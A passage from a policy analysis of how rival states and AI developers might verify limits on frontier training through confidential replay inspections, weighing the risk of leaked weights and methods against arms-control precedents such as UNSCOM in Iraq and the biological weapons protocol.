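| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
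| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of two slightly older open models | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are public | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are secret | 8 to 10 months |

The gap may be wider on secret tests because developers can't prepare their models for them. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the six-to-seven-month gap in cyber skills is probably a better guide to the value of stolen weights than the three-month gap in general ability.

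The order can also change quickly. When Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, on another index from the same testing firm (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An agreement that named one side the permanent leader could soon be out of date.

### Models that the public hasn't seen

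These estimates count only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap that matters for theft is therefore

actual gap = public gap + leader's private lead − laggard's private lead

where a private lead is how far a company's best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one, measured in months.

Private leads matter especially under replay because inspectors would check many runs before the developer released the model. If a leader finishes training three months before release, and its rival would match the model three months after release, then stealing the last checkpoint on the day training ends would gain the rival about six months, though it would still have to fine-tune the checkpoint. If the rival's own unreleased model is a month ahead of its public one, the gain falls to five months.

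IFP warns that a company that automates its own research could develop internal models increasingly far ahead of the ones it sells, though IFP calls the resulting risks speculative. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that each month of lead may now be worth more.

### Methods can flow both ways

Leaked weights that are three months ahead of a rival's give the rival about three months' advantage. A leaked training method stays useful until the rival would have discovered it anyway or something better replaces it. If a method cuts training compute by 20 percent and the rival would have taken 18 months to find it, the rival saves 20 percent of its training compute for those 18 months.

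A company that is behind can still have methods worth stealing, since a company short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. In their comparison, Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency can vary widely among developers of smaller models.

The leader may save more money from such a method than its inventor does. A 20 percent saving is worth $200 million a year to a company that spends $1 billion on training and $40 million to one that spends $200 million. The laggard might still value the method more, because export controls can prevent it from buying more chips at any price. Some methods also solve problems that only the laggard has, such as slow connections between older chips, and would be of little use to a leader.

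### The dispute over distillation

A laggard may worry more about what its training data would reveal than about anyone copying the data. Much of the suspicion concerns distillation, training one model on a stronger model's answers.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, says the six companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It alleges that they used proxies to get around regional restrictions and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out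 the cost of distilled data. In February, according to Lawfare, Anthropic had said that Chinese companies generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the US agencies provided no evidence. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China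 hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Both sides are partly right. The US agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate technique. It is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models. Chinese developers do distill American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice is mainstream in industry. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

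It is far less clear how much of China's progress the practice explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some of the US document's claims also don't fit the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used data from GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, and that it collected the data by mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this. The document also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Those two models were publicly released only 38 days apart, so if the claim is correct, the data probably went into a late stage of K3's training.

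Replay could provide better evidence, because the inspector would have the exact training data to test. If 1 percent of the data in the worked example came from Claude, the 100 replayed steps would include about 15,000 sequences of it. The US agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If the companies recorded those alterations, an inspector could search the training data for them. Even a yes-or-no result could lead to sanctions or a lawsuit, so an accused company would have good reason to demand that the agreement forbid such searches.

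### A laggard's other secrets

A replay can reveal which chips a developer used, since custom kernels run on only one type of chip and attestation identifies individual GPUs. If a Chinese developer had trained on chips it wasn't supposed to have, a leak could help American officials find its supplier and stop further deliveries. Losing that supply would seriously hurt a company already short of chips. The US government said in November that it would tighten its restrictions again.

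Some runs may also contain state or military data. Another Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained defense systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A company that works for the armed forces would want to keep foreign inspectors away from its military projects, though the review doesn't show that commercial Chinese models contain military data. American developers have government secrets too. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

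### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that gives its weights away has little to lose if a thief copies the final model, and it may even gain from wider use. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines.

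The weights remain valuable until the release. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro from October 23 and published the weights on November 4. During those 12 days, someone who had stolen the weights could have offered the same model without paying Moonshot. A leak from an inspection during training could have given competitors even more time.

Publishing the final weights also leaves the data, code, optimizer state and earlier checkpoints secret, but some information about the data may already be exposed. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and the weights of both are public. Anyone can therefore compare them and try the method Morris and colleagues used to find substitutes for fine-tuning data, whereas a replay would put the actual data at risk.

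A published model makes one check easier for an inspector. Anyone can round the last recorded checkpoint to the published number format and confirm that it matches the released model. The inspector still needs the secret files to check how the developer trained the model.

### Does inspection favor the laggard?

The claim is clearly right about weights, but the total loss depends on how likely each secret is to leak. In an example with invented numbers, inspections of either side have a 1 percent chance each year of leaking the weights and a 10 percent chance of leaking the methods, which are smaller and easier to steal. The leader's weights would save the laggard six months, and the leader's methods would save it three. The laggard's weights would save the leader no time, and the laggard's methods would save it one month.

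Leader's expected loss: 0.01 × 6 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.36 months

Laggard's expected loss: 0.01 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 months

With equal security, the leader loses about 11 days a year and the laggard about three, so the leader's lead shrinks by eight days on average. More than four-fifths of the leader's loss comes from leaked methods.

The result changes if an inspection might also expose the laggard's suppliers. A 5 percent chance of losing enough chips to set it back six months would add 0.3 months, which brings its expected loss to 0.4 months, slightly more than the leader's. So inspection probably favors the laggard if the tests stay strictly within the agreement and reveal nothing about chips or distillation.

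The leader's government may care more about the 1 percent chance of losing most of its lead at once than about the average loss. But only the risk that inspection adds counts against it. If spies already have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer's ordinary servers, inspection raises the total to about 6 percent.

### Matching access to the value of the model

An agreement could let inspectors see less of the leader's training than of the laggard's. This would protect the more valuable secrets, but the laggard would object that the most dangerous violations could then happen where inspectors see least.

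A fairer rule would depend on the model and apply to both sides. The replay room could test each checkpoint and report only whether it scored above the best published open-weight model. The inspector would get only a verdict for higher-scoring checkpoints, but could also see measured errors and read some of the code for lower-scoring ones. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, also sets common limits. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the sensors have agreed resolutions and that the observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight.

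This rule wouldn't delay the first verdict, but it would slow the investigation of a failure involving an advanced model. It also works better for weights than for methods, because the developer may use the same code for a weak model as for its best one.

### Inspectors from a third country

Inspectors from a country with no frontier developer would have less use for what they learned, though their government could still sell it or pass it to an ally. If the country had a lagging AI company, that company might gain more from a leak than either rival would.

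Even friendly countries might not get access. Asia Society describes a US order under export control law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. An inspection agreement would need an exemption from such export controls. Unless both sides had already approved a permanent team, vetting inspectors could add weeks or months to the time needed to detect a violation.

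### Waiting until the model is old

The two sides could also postpone the replay until the weights have lost most of their value. The developer would commit to the record during training, and the inspector would choose the segments soon afterward, so the developer would need to keep only the checkpoints for those segments. In the worked example, the 58 checkpoints for 29 segments would take up 812 TB, or about $37,000 in drives at the price used earlier.

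The right delay depends on how long after release a model is matched. In the earlier case of a model released three months after training and matched three months later, the parties would wait six months from the end of training. For cyber skills, which are matched six to seven months after release, they would wait nine or ten months.

Monthly inspections without a delay could catch forbidden training within about a month, perhaps before the run finished. With a six-month delay, the developer could finish the model and use it for half a year before anyone checked. A developer could do a lot of damage in that time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that about five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and the release of an open-weight model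 with similar abilities. Organizations with early access to Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A developer that secretly trained such a model could have spent those months exploiting them instead.

Delay also does little to protect methods, because a developer may use the same code in its next model. In the calculation above, a delay that made stolen weights worthless would reduce the leader's expected loss only from 0.36 to 0.30 months. A better compromise would be to run a sealed replay promptly and postpone only the wider access to code and data. The inspector would learn right away if a check failed but might wait months to find out why, and the developer would have to accept the risk of a leak from the sealed room.

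### Giving the leader something in return

If the leader would lose more from inspection, the laggard could offer something in exchange, such as limits on distillation, which Washington wants and inspectors could check by re-running training. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. China would also have to accept tests that could expose its companies' past conduct, unless the agreement covered only future training.

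Sharing can also serve the leader's interests. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidents, and that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing replay equipment could similarly benefit both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust.

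A leader could give the laggard access to its models in return for inspections of the laggard's training. That would give the laggard less reason to steal, but would also let it build a dangerous model sooner if it broke the agreement. Monthly checks may be enough if a violator needs six months to catch up, but they would often come too late if it needs only three weeks.

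## When does fear of espionage make developers and states refuse?

States often keep building weapons even when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute much of this failure to inspection. Each side has to see enough to catch the other cheating, but what its inspectors see may also help it win a war or an arms race. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much for the inspected state to be safe.

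### The trade-off between transparency and security

The argument has four premises:

- Two rivals would both gain from a limit, because arming is expensive and may provoke a costly response.
- Either will cheat in secret if it expects to get away with it.
- Access for inspectors makes cheating easier to detect, and enough access would make detection certain.
- Access also reveals other secrets, which can give the inspecting side an advantage.

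Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. It must reach some minimum, τₘᵢₙ, before cheating stops being worthwhile. It must also stay below a maximum, τₘₐₓ. Beyond that point, the inspecting state has learned so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep to the agreement. A deal is possible only if

τₘᵢₙ ≤ τₘₐₓ

For example, if inspectors need a 70 percent chance of catching a cheat, but any access that gives them more than a 50 percent chance exposes too much, the two sides can't agree. A better inspection method that raised that limit to 80 percent would make a deal possible.

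The minimum is higher when a violation would be quick, decisive or hard to tell from permitted work. The maximum is lower when the restricted activity shares a building with other secrets. Both problems apply to AI training. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Replaying a training run is harder still because the evidence itself is secret.

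The fourth premise is crucial. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. With perfect detection, the inspecting side would be no worse off after a violation than if it had never signed. A replay that revealed only an accurate verdict would therefore remove the obstacle. But their model leaves out false alarms. They say a modest rate would change little, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain because honest states might be punished too.

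Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, since spies could watch a large ship under construction for years. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain refused. Its navy feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal. The final treaty used narrower methods, such as the scanner at Votkinsk.

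### Objections to the theory

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we need to know whether adversaries will negotiate at all before we ask how to verify an agreement. States can also have motives that the theory leaves out. Cameron (2020) describes Cold War arms control in *What History Can Teach* as partly a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

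Domestic politics is another rival explanation for refusal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. The test ban talks of 1963 suggest that this reply is incomplete. As Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' figures. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

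The theory also assumes that detected cheating leads to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a government would ignore a failed replay, the developer would have put its secrets at risk for nothing.

Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40 percent of the failures to limit arms.

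The theory may understate the problem for AI. Knowing the layout of a military base is mainly useful in a conflict, whereas a stolen training method helps a rival's companies in peacetime, even if both governments keep the agreement.

### When joining is worth the risk

A simple inequality captures that everyday loss. A party should join if

V > p × L + B

V is the value of verified restraint compared with having no agreement, p is the chance that inspection causes a leak, L is the cost of a leak, and B is the burden of inspection, such as staff time and delays. If V is 10, L is 100 and B is 2, the party should join only if

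p < (10 − 2) / 100 = 8%

Confidential replay changes more than p. Guards and extra clusters add to the burden. If the shielding works well enough that only a small secret could escape, L falls. The verdict may also be less convincing than a full inspection, which lowers V. In this invented example, the chance of a leak is 20 percent if inspectors see everything and 3 percent if the replay is sealed:

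| Arrangement | V | L | B | Highest acceptable p | Assumed p | Join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors see everything | 10 | 100 | 2 | 8% | 20% | No |
| Sealed replay | 10 | 100 | 4 | 6% | 3% | Yes |
| Sealed replay; only methods could leak | 10 | 40 | 4 | 15% | 3% | Yes |
| The same, with a less convincing verdict | 7 | 40 | 4 | 7.5% | 3% | Yes |

In the second row, sealing the replay makes inspection cost more, so the party will tolerate less risk of a leak. The party still joins because sealing lowers the risk by much more than it lowers the party's tolerance.

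If the benefit of 10 covers a ten-year agreement, the 8 percent limit also covers all ten years, which allows a risk of only about 0.8 percent a year. Nobody can measure risks that small for equipment that no state has yet seriously tried to attack. Daley expects the inspected state to assume the worst. If its engineers estimate a risk of 1 percent and its security service estimates 15 percent, the state will probably act on the higher estimate.

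Fear of espionage can change the decision only when V is greater than B. A state that expects a permanent advantage from winning the race may see no value in restraint, and would refuse even if nothing could leak. Daley makes the same point about a leader that expects its advantage to last. A leader with more to lose from a leak needs a lower p. If L is 200 instead of 100, the highest p it can accept falls from 8 to 4 percent.

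A company may refuse inspections that its government would accept, because the public gets most of the benefit from restraint while the company bears the burden of inspection and any loss of secrets. If the company values restraint at only 1 and puts the burden of inspection at 2, it will refuse however good the security is. The government would have to pay for the inspections or require them by law.

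### How the United States used inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that it did. The United States lent UNSCOM experts and equipment, and used some of the access this gave it to spy on Iraq.

The Clinton administration confirmed that American technicians, at UNSCOM's request, installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services, which UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

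Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a Washington Post report on a second operation, in which American technicians hid antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to UNSCOM's work. The Post's sources were unnamed US officials, and the White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

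Former inspector Scott Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organized it. CBS News noted that Ritter did not offer proof of every claim.

Saddam Hussein had good reason to worry about inspections, because the organization that hid Iraq's weapons programs also protected him personally, and the presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at sites like these. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime.

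Iraq had other motives. It had concealed most of its biological weapons program until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, and it planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended. Its leaders also came to believe that no amount of cooperation would get the sanctions lifted. The newspaper reports can't have caused the refusal, because Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998, five months before the first report appeared.

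The accusations did make it harder to restore inspections. UNSCOM's credibility suffered, and Russia called for its abolition. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and two heads of UNSCOM worried that the accusations would hamper verification of later agreements. According to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), by August 2000 the CIA said it was difficult to judge the state of Iraq's programs and that Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996.

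The case is strong evidence that a state will exploit inspections even when an international body runs them, but weaker evidence that espionage alone makes states refuse. A UN panel recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments, which would help with disloyal inspectors but not with rigged equipment. The camera system did its official job while its builder used it for something else, and a replay cluster supplied by one side could be misused in the same way.

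### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Negotiators spent six and a half years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

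Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said a factory's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment could show what made it efficient. A company would have to cover so much that it might look suspicious, and a competitor could make false accusations that the company could disprove only by revealing more. A developer that covered most of its screens during a replay would have the same problem.

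In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) dispute that the danger was serious. They list eleven reports of practice visits, in countries from Australia to Iran, and say these showed minimal risk to secrets. No country would have received more than seven of the protocol's random visits a year, while the US Food and Drug Administration alone made about 22,000 inspections. Mahley had also told Congress ten months earlier that chemical weapons inspections had cost the United States no sensitive military or commercial information. He was then confident that biological sites could be protected equally well.

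Concern about commercial secrets was probably not decisive. Mahley said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant, and that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information. Washington therefore put V in the inequality close to zero, so better protection of secrets would not have been enough. It also wanted to shield its defenses against biological weapons, doubted that the Senate would approve the protocol, and objected to other countries' attempts to weaken export controls.

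The change of president may have mattered too. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. But Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. The United States was the only country at the final talks that didn't support the draft.

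Countries with fewer secrets had less sympathy for the problem. According to Mahley, one delegation called commercial secrets "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and wanted the text to stop mentioning them. A country that is behind in AI might take a similar view of a leading country's training methods.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections show that states will agree in a treaty to very intrusive inspections. But no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and 2021. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that the organization's Executive Council can block a request by a three-quarters majority.

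States did suspect violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting an inspection. In 2018, a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considers requesting an inspection in response and calls that option "uncharted territory".

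Fear of espionage doesn't directly explain why a state might not request an inspection, since the accuser isn't the one letting inspectors in. But it may fear a retaliatory request to inspect its own sites. It might also have to reveal how it learned of the violation, or the inspectors might find nothing and clear a guilty state. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons matters most.

Challenge inspections therefore don't prove that managed access works against a determined cheat. The convention's routine inspections are better evidence, because members do host them, and Mahley's testimony suggests that hosts can protect their secrets during them. An AI agreement would benefit from routine replays too, with a computer choosing the segments at random every month, so that nobody has to make an accusation to start one.

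### Where states and developers stand

Support for confidential verification has grown in 2026, mostly among people who can't commit a government to it. In November, Shih and colleagues, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say some of the methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements China and the United States both accept will require more testing and work with public authorities.

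Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that rivals should build verification technology first instead of waiting for trust, and that independent checks should not expose weights or trade secrets. Dong says cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some narrow claims, but nobody can yet prove a frontier training run this way. Dong also complains that Washington's safety standards serve American companies, so a replay system designed only by Americans would probably meet the same suspicion in Beijing.

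The US and Chinese governments have said less. According to Asia Society, China announced talks on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to argue that a deal needs a way for each side to check the other.

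Developers' staff have also called for such tools. Amodo describes the signers of the July statement as leading figures from all the major AI developers. But the statement is weak evidence that the signers' companies would open a training run to a rival's inspectors, because asking the government to support research is much easier.

Skeptics doubt that better technology would change many minds. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Its argument is about arms control in general, but if correct, it would rule out most replays between rivals. Even people who work on verification are divided. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 workshop participants couldn't agree on how much a tested, ready system would influence political leaders. Some thought governments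 currently favor faster AI development whether or not they can verify a slowdown.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. The preparations include inspection methods that protect secrets and a partial system that states could expand quickly.

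Less ambitious proposals avoid much of the problem. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which requires much less than mutual inspection.

### Telling a pretext from a real fear

A developer can use secrecy as an excuse to hide forbidden training, or something embarrassing but unrelated to the agreement, such as pirated books or smuggled chips. Its government may not know the real reason. During the INF negotiations, Soviet leaders concluded that their military resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

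Mistaking a state's fear of espionage for evidence of cheating can be worse than accepting a false excuse. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence that it still had weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be obstructing them to protect his regime.

Confidential replay makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose 10 of 100 developers are cheating. Eight of the cheats refuse an open inspection, but so do 18 of the 90 honest developers, because they fear losing their secrets. Of those who refuse, 31 percent are cheating. If the replay is confidential and only two honest developers refuse, along with the same eight cheats, the share rises to 80 percent.

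The timing of a refusal is another clue to its motive. A developer that fears a leak from the replay room has much the same reason to refuse every segment. It looks more suspicious when a developer accepts replays for months and then objects to a particular segment after the inspector has chosen it. The developer might still have an innocent reason, such as a customer's confidential data in that segment, but it could have declared the data in advance.

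Technical objections are harder to judge because they often contain some truth. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying. Daley expects similar tactics over AI, with political demands presented as engineering requirements. Someone can always describe another way for a replay room to leak, and each new safeguard takes time to build.

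### How an agreement might treat refusal

As with failed replays, a rule that treated every refusal as guilt would invite abusive demands, but if refusal cost nothing, cheats would refuse whenever the inspector picked the wrong segment. A compromise would be to treat the run as unverified and set deadlines, for example:

1. Within a week, the developer says which secret is at risk and how it could escape. It must keep all the files in the meantime.
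2. It proposes another check that would answer the same question, such as a replay at a different site.
3. A panel that both sides trust tests the alleged leak, using a published model so that no secrets are at risk.
4. If the leak is real, the two sides fix the equipment before the replay. If not, the developer has 30 days to comply.
5. If it still refuses, penalties begin automatically.

Daley recommends a similar panel for disputed technical claims. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Daley also suggests penalties for violations, including closer inspection and loss of access to the other side's market. Imposing these penalties automatically would partly answer the National Institute for Public Policy's objection, because no government would have to choose between punishing a violation and saving the agreement.

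Some penalties could apply without anyone deciding that the developer had cheated. If the agreement limits total training compute, it could count an unverified run as if its chips had worked at full speed throughout. If it bans certain training data, it could forbid the developer to release the model or use it internally until a replay has passed, though enforcing a ban on internal use would need separate inspections.

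The inspected side would need protection from pointless demands, perhaps through a yearly limit on extra replays or a council that could reject a request, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either state could still withdraw, but it would then lose its right to inspect the other side. That loss would matter most to a state worried about what its rival is training.
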